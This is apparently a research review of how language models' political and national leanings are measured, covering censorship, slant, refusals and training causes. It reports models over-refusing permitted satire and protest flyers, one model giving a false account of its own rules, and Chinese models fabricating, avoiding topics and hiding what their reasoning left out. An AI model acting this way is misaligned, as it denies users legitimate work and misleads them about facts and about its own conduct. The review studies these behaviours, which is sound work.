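Language may help explain another apparent conflict. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese and American models described political figures differently, but they prompted each group in its own country's language, so some of the contrast may come from the language. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that in the same study a single model could lean differently in the two languages. Opinions about Hong Kong activists are also much more political than opinions about divorce, and a developer may have reason to control what a model says about the activists and ignore what it says about divorce.

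### Models beyond Sweden

Haslett and colleagues used only two populations, so a model could be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be far from both. In a wider comparison in June 2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models in English and placed them on a cultural map of the world's countries. An earlier map by Tao and colleagues, which appears in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*, showed only five models, all from OpenAI, so it couldn't compare models developed in different countries.

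Maps of this kind reduce a country's answers to two scores based on only ten of the survey's questions, according to *ai values*, a project that extends Tao's work. One axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional religious and family values to secular ones. Security here means people's livelihoods and safety, so the map shows little about how a model would weigh the security of the state.

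Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that all but one of the models were in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further in that direction than Sweden, the most extreme country. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that DeepSeek was the most secular of all. "American" is a poor label for answers like these. The one model outside the self-expression half was Talkie, whose developers trained it only on text from before 1931, and even Talkie was less traditional than Latin American and African countries.

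A country's position on the map is an average, so many Swedes presumably also fall beyond Sweden's position. Each score is based on so few questions that a couple of unusual answers could move a model a long way. The exact positions are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which is that nearly every developer's models cluster in a part of the map with few countries.

The developer's country again explained little about where a model fell on the map. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were in almost the same place, while R1 and DeepSeek's own V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular range. It makes little sense to speak of a Chinese position, since two models from one company can differ that much.

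Chinese models avoid subjects that are sensitive for Beijing, such as Taiwan's independence, yet many give progressive answers about same-sex marriage, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*. Such a model could follow its government's line closely and still poorly reflect what most Chinese people think about marriage.

### Do the answers predict decisions?

All these studies give models tests designed for humans. Sun and Wang object that a collectivism scale assumes a respondent with a self to describe, which a language model doesn't have. The objection would be serious if the scores were meant to measure a model's beliefs. But a value emphasis is only a pattern in a model's answers, so a questionnaire is useful if its results predict how the model will respond when someone asks for help with an actual decision, and researchers can test whether they do.

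Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this question using Swiss politics. He gave 66 models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, after giving them the official summaries. Both are *forced-choice tests*, in which the model must pick one of a few given answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote on 98% of the referendums in the main version of the test, which left eight models to compare.

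On the questionnaire, the models tended to agree most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. On the referendums, they agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. All eight models shifted in this direction.

A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. A real relationship could go undetected in a sample that small, so the shift shared by all eight models is the firmer result. That shift is consistent with the comparison of ten models, whose priorities differed between a questionnaire of general statements and concrete dilemmas.

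Barmettler favours the explanation that some models tend to oppose any change. xAI's Grok voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral's model on 83%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A questionnaire about principles could easily miss this tendency. The councillor's assistant might agree with every general statement in favour of innovation and then advise her against each proposal to license robotaxis.

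But the two tests don't differ enough in concreteness to support this explanation. Smartvote also asks about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler's prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main version of the referendum test left such arguments out. The questionnaire also had four possible answers and the referendums only two. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shift, and a one-word vote is still quite different from advice. The study shows that two reasonable tests can place the same model at different political positions, so neither result should be treated as the definitive measure of the model's values.

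The assistants' answers can also be compared directly with the referendum results. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the majority of Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 votes, while Grok's did in about 60%. GPT-5.4's training data may have included the results. Barmettler found no significant fall in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes.

The models represent disagreement within a population especially poorly. On the Smartvote questionnaire, leading models from 19 families agreed with one another 92% of the time on average, more than politicians from the same Swiss party did (89%). The developer's country didn't predict a model's position here either. The 66 models came from five countries, none of them Switzerland, so the study doesn't show whether Apertus would come closer to Swiss opinion. It would have trouble doing better than GPT-5.4 on the referendums.

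Language affected the models' answers even within Switzerland. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half. Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. A Swiss government that wanted an assistant to reflect its people's values would have to choose which language's answers to assess.

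Regulators who want to monitor national values therefore need more than a translated survey. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes a standard way to ask models about values from the World Values Survey and compare their answers with samples from different countries. Also testing models on real local decisions, in every language people use, would show whether the survey results apply to those decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* has models choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, over thousands of pairs. That should give a steadier ranking than a handful of questions, but someone would still have to check whether a model that ranks one country above another also gives different advice about the two countries' robotaxis.

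## Whether assistants follow their government's political line

The values surveys cover few of the subjects on which governments insist on particular answers, so researchers test whether an assistant follows its government's line by asking it about dissidents, protests and leaders. They must also check what the replies leave out, because an assistant can serve a government without stating an opinion.

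### Silence, slant and falsehood

Suppose taxi drivers block a road to protest against the robotaxis, the police arrest twenty of them, and the government would rather nobody discussed it. The councillor asks her assistant what happened. Declining to answer, or describing the protest but withholding the arrests even when she asks about them, is *silence*. Saying that police restored order after drivers blocked an ambulance route may be accurate, but it is *slant* because it makes the drivers seem solely to blame. Saying that the police made no arrests is a *falsehood*.

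Of refusal, slant and falsehood, only falsehood makes an assistant strictly inaccurate. An assistant could refuse every question about its government and never state anything untrue. But a refusal is often the easiest of the three for the councillor to deal with, because she can see it and look elsewhere. She can't detect slant without a second account to compare, and she has no reason to look for one when the assistant states a falsehood confidently.

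A government may not be responsible for any of this. Models also refuse out of caution, favor one side because of their training text, and make up facts about obscure people. A useful test therefore has to compare models from different countries on the same questions.

### Refusals about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They drew 145 questions from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. They held 100 conversations with each model (fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot), asking the questions in a new random order each time.

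BaiChuan refused about 60% of questions in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance could count as a refusal. But their count agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time, so such errors can't explain a gap as large as the one between BaiChuan and GPT-4o, which never refused.

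The reason the Chinese models refused is harder to establish. They may have learned from Chinese text from which censors had already removed mentions of certain events. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Every model they could compare refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin.

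The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 of the 145 questions that covered less sensitive subjects, which the government allows people to discuss or publicises itself. Pan and Xu chose them by their own judgement and confirmed that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on them. If the Chinese models refused questions because they were technically weaker or built for customers with different tastes, they should have refused these harmless ones too.

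This is good evidence that the Chinese models weren't simply worse, but weaker evidence against the training-text explanation, because dissidents and protests are the subjects that censors remove from Chinese text. Another clue is that the version of ChatGLM in the study, which came out before China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. But that is one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

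Pan and Xu's study is observational, and they state that it doesn't establish that regulation produced the refusals. They still think companies' compliance with censorship requirements is a plausible explanation. The pattern across subjects supports this view, and no other explanation they consider accounts for the whole pattern.

The percentages may understate how often people in China get no answer. Pan and Xu sent their questions directly to the models, not through the companies' apps. When they tried some systems by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the topic and then erased the conversation from the chat history. Some refusals also affect people with no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

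### Wrong answers and official talking points

Pan and Xu also measured accuracy, calling an answer "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist and had been arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models.

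Two of the four Chinese models were therefore no less accurate than the American ones. BaiChuan's figure may be low partly because it refused some questions, and a refusal can't contain a wrong answer. The automated check also matched human judges only 83% of the time, so a difference of two or three points means little, though DeepSeek's excess is much larger.

The inaccurate answers followed three patterns. In a *refutation*, the model disputed the question. When asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one, and added that everyone should obey the law. In *avoidance*, the model left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as lawfully creating "a clean space". In *fabrication*, the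 model made up facts. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Of these examples, only the answer about Liu is plainly false. The reply about Wei may be literally true, because Chinese officials have no reason to call him a democracy activist. The reply about the internet omits the firewall and gives a slanted description of the rest. The 22% figure for DeepSeek therefore probably overstates how often its answers contained false statements.

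A false answer about a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily repeat a government claim. The Chinese government doesn't claim that Liu was Japanese, for example. The error may have occurred because the model's training data contained little about him, although censorship could be why it contained so little.

The detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, is a clearer case. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, which is false and suits Beijing. Researchers asked the same question of a model distilled from DeepSeek's, meaning one trained to imitate it. That model answered that, on the evidence, the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A single question can't show how often this happens,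 but a distilled model evidently doesn't have to inherit every official falsehood. This is encouraging for projects such as SEA-LION, whose makers trained one version to imitate a large Chinese model.

Three of Pan and Xu's Chinese models date from 2023 and DeepSeek's from early 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to current products. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI asked it political questions and measured the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of an earlier DeepSeek model, but only 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

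CAISI calls the model "highly censored in Chinese", but the score measures how much the model repeats the Party's talking points, not how often it refuses to answer. A model that refused to answer would presumably repeat none. Answers that agree with a talking point are sometimes false and sometimes only slanted, because some talking points are true. For example, the Party often mentions the true fact that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped poverty.

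The gap between languages is larger than Pan and Xu's results would suggest. Kimi would have given the Party's positions fairly rarely to an Indonesian official writing in English, but much more often to a Singaporean writing in Chinese. Other Chinese models may not follow this pattern. iHLS, a news site, describes an earlier CAISI test in which DeepSeek's answers to 190 questions on Chinese history and politics reflected Party narratives in both languages.

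CAISI is an interested party. Its report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the report found that DeepSeek echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as American models did. Independent academics found that Chinese models differed from American ones in the same direction, so there is little reason to think CAISI invented the effect. But CAISI decided which narratives counted as misleading and used American models as the reference. Its test also contained no American talking points, so it could not have detected loyalty to Washington in an American model.

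CAISI may since have stopped publishing such results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had instructed it to study them in the AI Action Plan. Khanna is an opposition politician relying on press reports, but his complaint is consistent with CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, whose stated aims are to assess capabilities, security and safeguards. Coverage of CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4, such as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, concentrates on how far the model lags behind American ones. Published scores for political content therefore seem to stop with models from late 2025, and claims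 about how far the newest Chinese models follow Beijing's line rest mostly on individual examples.

### Slant in descriptions of political figures

Counting refusals and false statements misses slant, because an answer can be slanted without refusing or saying anything false. Buyl and colleagues give several reasons to distrust measurements of slant that rely on asking a model for its political opinions. Models are sensitive to the exact wording of direct questions and, in multiple-choice tests, to the position of the options. People seldom ask an assistant to complete a political questionnaire, so the results may not carry over to normal use. A questionnaire also covers only the disagreements chosen in advance, such as left against right, and a Chinese and an American model might disagree about something else.

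Their alternative was the two-step test mentioned earlier, in which models wrote about political figures and then rated what they had written. The request to describe someone doesn't hint at a political test and resembles what a student might type. The second step is still a forced choice, from "very negative" to "very positive", but the model only has to judge a text, not state an opinion.

This design also has weaknesses. A model whose baseline for a certain leader is praise might rate a flattering description of that leader as neutral. The score also can't distinguish between omission, slant and falsehood. A description of a general could count as positive whether it omitted his war crimes, mentioned them after three paragraphs on his courage, or denied them.

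To see what the models disagreed about, the researchers labelled each figure with tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union, and compared average scores for each tag. The models' answers differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for about 55% of the variation. A second scale, from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several great powers, accounted for about 11%.

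Two models built for Arabic speakers, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were the most nationalist. Compared with models from elsewhere, they were less favourable towards figures associated with human rights, peace, equality and minorities, and more favourable towards figures tagged as involved in corruption. Three Russian models, including Sberbank's GigaChat, were relatively favourable towards figures tagged with anti-imperialism or nationalisation, and towards figures with either of the two opposing tags about the United States. Western models tended to favour figures associated with human rights and multiculturalism.

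Models from several countries have a slant, but it is less clear that they follow their governments. A Saudi model's coolness towards human rights activists could come from the state, the public or Arabic text in general, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. Two small Gulf models are also weak evidence about the whole region. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, but its models are from 2024 or earlier, and the Russian ones predate Russia's new AI law and its values check.

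Comparing models from the same country is a useful control because their makers share a government. A single US government line can't have produced both ends of the range among the American models. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

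Chinese companies' assistants also differed from one another, although all the companies are subject to the same rules. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's assistant preferred those associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two also took opposite sides between America and Europe on the one hand and China and Russia on the other. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for customers at home while Alibaba wants to do well on international rankings. This is a guess about motives, but the differences show that a firm can satisfy the censors and still have plenty of choice in how its assistant responds.

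Ratings of political leaders are a more direct test of whether a model follows its government, since such a model would presumably rate that government's leader highly. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o mini, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

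All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Every model except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively. DeepSeek rated him favourably overall but slightly below neutral on human rights. It also rated Putin higher than the Western models did. Even so, it consistently preferred Macron to Xi.

Only DeepSeek rated its own country's leader higher than the other models did. Mistral didn't rate Macron higher than the rest did, and the two American models rated the sitting American president unfavourably. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly, although Elon Musk, who runs the company behind it, had publicly taken the opposite view. The Western models' shared preferences matched the positions of most European governments at the time, but also those of most European newspapers, so the ratings can't distinguish between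 the two explanations.

These ratings come from direct opinion questions, which have the weaknesses that Buyl and colleagues describe, but they do seem to predict how a model responds to false claims. Chang and colleagues presented GPT and DeepSeek with false claims that glorified or attacked leaders. The more favourably a model rated a leader, the more readily it agreed with false claims glorifying him. The link was weaker for false attacks, and DeepSeek blocked those about Xi and Macron. A slant in a leader's favour may therefore make a model less accurate about him, mainly when the false claim is flattering.

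DeepSeek also writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. When Chang and colleagues asked it to rate Xi, this text routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and the final answer left them out. They treat this as a sign of explicit instructions. Such text doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, but it would be odd for DeepSeek to generate it if training had never touched on the subject. A user who read only the rating would see a mild slant but wouldn't know that the model had avoided these topics.

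### American models and authoritarian rulers

American models also limit what they say about certain governments, though not their own. In August 2026 several outlets reported that American assistants avoid criticising authoritarian rulers. Their main source was the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech on its platforms, and Meta's model was among the ten it tested.

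The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). In March 2026 they asked each model, in English and from an Australian internet address, to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive one, but individual models differed widely.

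| Model | Developer's country | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
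| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

The Chinese models can't be identified from these figures alone. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, because they asked for information about China, mostly on subjects that Beijing censors, while the Board asked for protest material about ten places. The American models in Pan and Xu's study answered nearly everything, but an assistant may explain why people protest against a king and still decline to write a flyer for them.

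Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers that the researchers requested against Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against each of Xi, the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to write one about Turkey's president, it said its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". That was false, since it wrote the flyers against Trump and Charles. A refusal can therefore include a false claim about the assistant's own rules, even if it says nothing false about politics, and users can't easily check that claim.

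The United States has no law against mocking the king of Thailand, so these refusals don't follow the American government's political line. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes them as reflecting "Chinese-style censorship". That claim goes further than the evidence, since the Board found an association with restrictive laws but states that it can't determine the cause.

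Concern for people's safety is one possible cause. Handing out a flyer against the Thai king can lead to prison, unlike handing out one against King Charles. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, and several refusals mentioned danger to individuals or the local law on insulting royalty. If so, the models are putting the security of persons ahead of free expression, a value emphasis some users would agree with. Refusing would still be strange when the user is an Australian who wants to protest in Brisbane.

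Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation. It is a democracy where people can safely criticise the president, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the model treated anything related to a dispute with China as sensitive, regardless of who was at risk.

According to *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* in The Gold Report, Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, suggests two explanations, a safety feature and inattention by the companies. The newsletter also reports Anthropic's reply that its newer models make fewer unnecessary refusals. This is plausible, since the Claude models that the Board tested came out in 2025.

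The Board tested only in English. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, researchers at American universities have separately warned that government-influenced text in other languages, including state media, can affect American models. When that happens, the models give slanted or false answers, which a count of refusals would miss.

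The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions, and the answers suggest that the refusals don't come from sympathy for authoritarian governments. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also less likely to recommend protesting against the restrictive ones, but they usually cited the danger to the protester and seldom praised the government. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion about supporting the authorities in a restrictive country, including the Chinese Communist Party, it answered no.

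## Where in training national leanings arise

A slant in an assistant's answers could come from pretraining, if much of the text that the model learns from repeats official views, or from post-training, when the developer rewards some answers over others. A slanted answer doesn't show which stage caused it. A government could influence a foreign company's assistant through pretraining just by publishing a great deal, but to influence post-training it would need some power over the developer. Two papers from 2026 point to different stages.

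### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) traces governments' influence on models to pretraining. Its evidence comes from six studies, five of them about China.

The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds about 530,000 articles that, by their estimate, Chinese newspapers printed on orders from the central government. The other holds about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Of about 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched.

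That is about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. This overstates the gap, because it counts state media text copied anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages from a single site. When the researchers also searched for Wikipedia's wording elsewhere, the ratio fell to 12. The share of matches was much higher in documents that mentioned leaders or political institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking official websites.

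OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced a near copy of the rest. They did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. These completions are better explained by memory than by guessing the only sensible ending, because the official openings had more possible endings in CulturaX than the ordinary ones did.

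A model can memorise a slogan without its other answers changing. The third study therefore tested what such text does to a model's opinions. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, on similar topics and from the same years
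- ordinary web pages that didn't match the state-coordinated articles

The researchers gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama model without the extra Chinese text. A result of 50% would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged the model's answer more favourable almost 80% of the time.

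All three kinds of text moved the model in this direction, but the scripted news moved it furthest. The scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled papers and covered similar subjects, so training on Chinese news in general can't explain the whole effect. The answers also changed in substance. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country that "fully reflects people's democracy".

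The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and reached the same conclusions. But both times they trained the model on the Chinese articles at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain best what they were trained on last. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's opinions, but it gives little idea of how much such news has changed ChatGPT's.

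### The same question in two languages

If text from state media had influenced commercial models, the influence should be strongest in the language of that text. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers into a single language so that nobody could tell which was which, and nine research assistants compared them. On questions about China, they judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With an AI judge and a slightly different set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

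The sixth study went beyond China to 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Local media therefore probably supply much of the training text in that language about the country's politics. Four commercial models answered questions about each country in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the local-language answer was slightly more critical. These models are now old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

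This last result is a correlation, and other things could produce it. People who live under a controlled press may praise their government out of fear or conviction, and its critics may write from abroad in English. Post-training could also contribute. American companies may well do it more thoroughly in English, which could leave flattering answers in Turkmen uncorrected. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. The third study is the strongest evidence because it is the only one in which the researchers changed the text themselves.

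Waight and colleagues describe Beijing's influence on American models so far as indirect and unintentional, but worry that governments will now try to influence models deliberately. State media have an advantage because they are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies for using their articles. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be largest when an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text.

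One of their extra comparisons is hard to explain by the language of the training text alone. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o the same questions in the same language and had GPT-4o judge the answers. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. DeepSeek may have used different pretraining text from OpenAI, or it may have post-trained its model differently. To separate these possible causes, researchers need to compare the same model before and after post-training.

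### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and finished chat versions of seven open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Both versions of each model share the same pretraining, so any difference between them should come from post-training.

The researchers wrote 79 short disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace, and the second shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second says the intrusion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers filled in the names from a set of eight countries, which gives 28 possible pairs.

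They didn't count the answers. They read off the probability that the model gave to "A" and to "B" as its next word, which also shows how strong a preference is. The *odds* for China are the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds for China = ln(probability of China / probability of the other country)

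A score of 0 means no preference. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and −1 means the same odds against it.

Some models tend to choose the letter A whichever country it stands for, so the researchers ran every dispute twice with the countries in opposite positions and averaged the two scores. A model that gives A a probability of 80% whatever the countries are scores ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39, when China is A and −1.39 when China is B. The average is 0, which is correct because the model's choice doesn't depend on the country. A model that chose China 80% of the time as A and 60% as B would score +1.39 and +0.41. The average of 0.90 means a preference for China of about 2.5 to 1 after removing the letter bias.

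Some versions of the disputes also named the aggressor first, and others named the defender first. For each dispute, the researchers asked which country acted *more* justifiably and, separately, which acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Only 31 of the 79 disputes passed this check often enough for the main analysis, though a looser cut-off that kept 75 gave results in the same direction.

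The table shows the scores for China of the four Chinese models when the researchers prompted them in English.

| Model | Developer | Base model | After post-training | Change | Odds for China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 18 to 1 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 1.2 to 1 |
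| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 0.5 to 1 |

Qwen changed by far the most. Its base model was close to neutral, with slightly less than even odds of favouring China, and its finished model favoured China by about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in the odds, but that figure is the final odds. The shift was about 21-fold, a change of 3.06 in log-odds.

The three Western models (Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and the French company Mistral's 7B model) all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Therefore, all of the seven models except Yi moved towards their maker's side, where "side" means only for or against China. In English, the finished Mistral model scored −1.46 on France, so it did not favour its own country.

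Qwen's leaning doesn't seem to depend on facts about China. When Bladon and Bent used invented countries, Qwen gave its highest score to the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and its lowest to the English-sounding Bretherland. It also favored China much more in disputes with Japan or the United States, where it scored above 4, than in disputes with Indonesia, where it scored 0.78. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut its overall score on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37.

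### How much weight the seven pairs can bear

Six of the seven models shifted in the same direction, but this could be due to chance. If each model were equally likely to move either way, there would be 128 equally likely sets of results, and 16 of them would be at least as lopsided as six to one. This gives a p-value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second test, which accounts for the size of each shift, gives 0.032, but it includes GLM and Mistral, whose figures are the least reliable.

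Unlike the other base models, GLM's had strong preferences among countries before post-training. Post-training weakened these preferences, whereas it strengthened those of the other six models. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained this "base" model on some instructions and answers, in which case it can't show what GLM preferred before post-training. Without GLM, five of six models moved towards their maker's side, and the p-value from the coin-flip test rises to about 0.22.

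Mistral's models rarely answered "A" or "B". The base model gave the two answers a combined probability of 0.04%, and the finished model gave them 9% in English. The score is a ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be calculated even when both are tiny, but it then describes a choice the model would almost never make.

The other base models put nearly all their probability on A or B, but a neutral score might not mean that a base model has no leaning. A multiple-choice question may not draw out associations that would appear if the model were continuing a news story. Bladon and Bent accept that, in general, post-training might only make an existing leaning detectable by their test, but they think Qwen's result points more towards a new one.

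The test may also exaggerate how much a user would notice. When the finished models wrote a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. It then picked China about half the time, because it tended to choose whichever country was option B. But the disputes leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where a Chinese developer has most reason to control the answers, so the test could also have missed the largest leanings.

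All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most are old. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024 and Baichuan 2 from 2023. The results may not apply to the much larger models that people use now.

The general claim that post-training moves models towards their maker's side is therefore plausible but unproven. The claim about Qwen is much better supported, since the test worked on both versions of the model and the change was very large. Qwen's base model did not take China's side in such disputes, which suggests that Chinese text alone is not enough to make a model do so. Alibaba may not have intended the change, because post-training that aims only at helpful or harmless answers could shift a model's view of countries as a side effect. Bladon and Bent can't tell which part of the process was responsible.

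### Whether both explanations can be true

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In their third study, Waight and colleagues changed the text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent compared models with and without post-training but kept the text the same, so their experiment can't show that text doesn't matter. The papers also measured different things, and a model could describe the Communist Party warmly while still blaming China for shooting down an aircraft.

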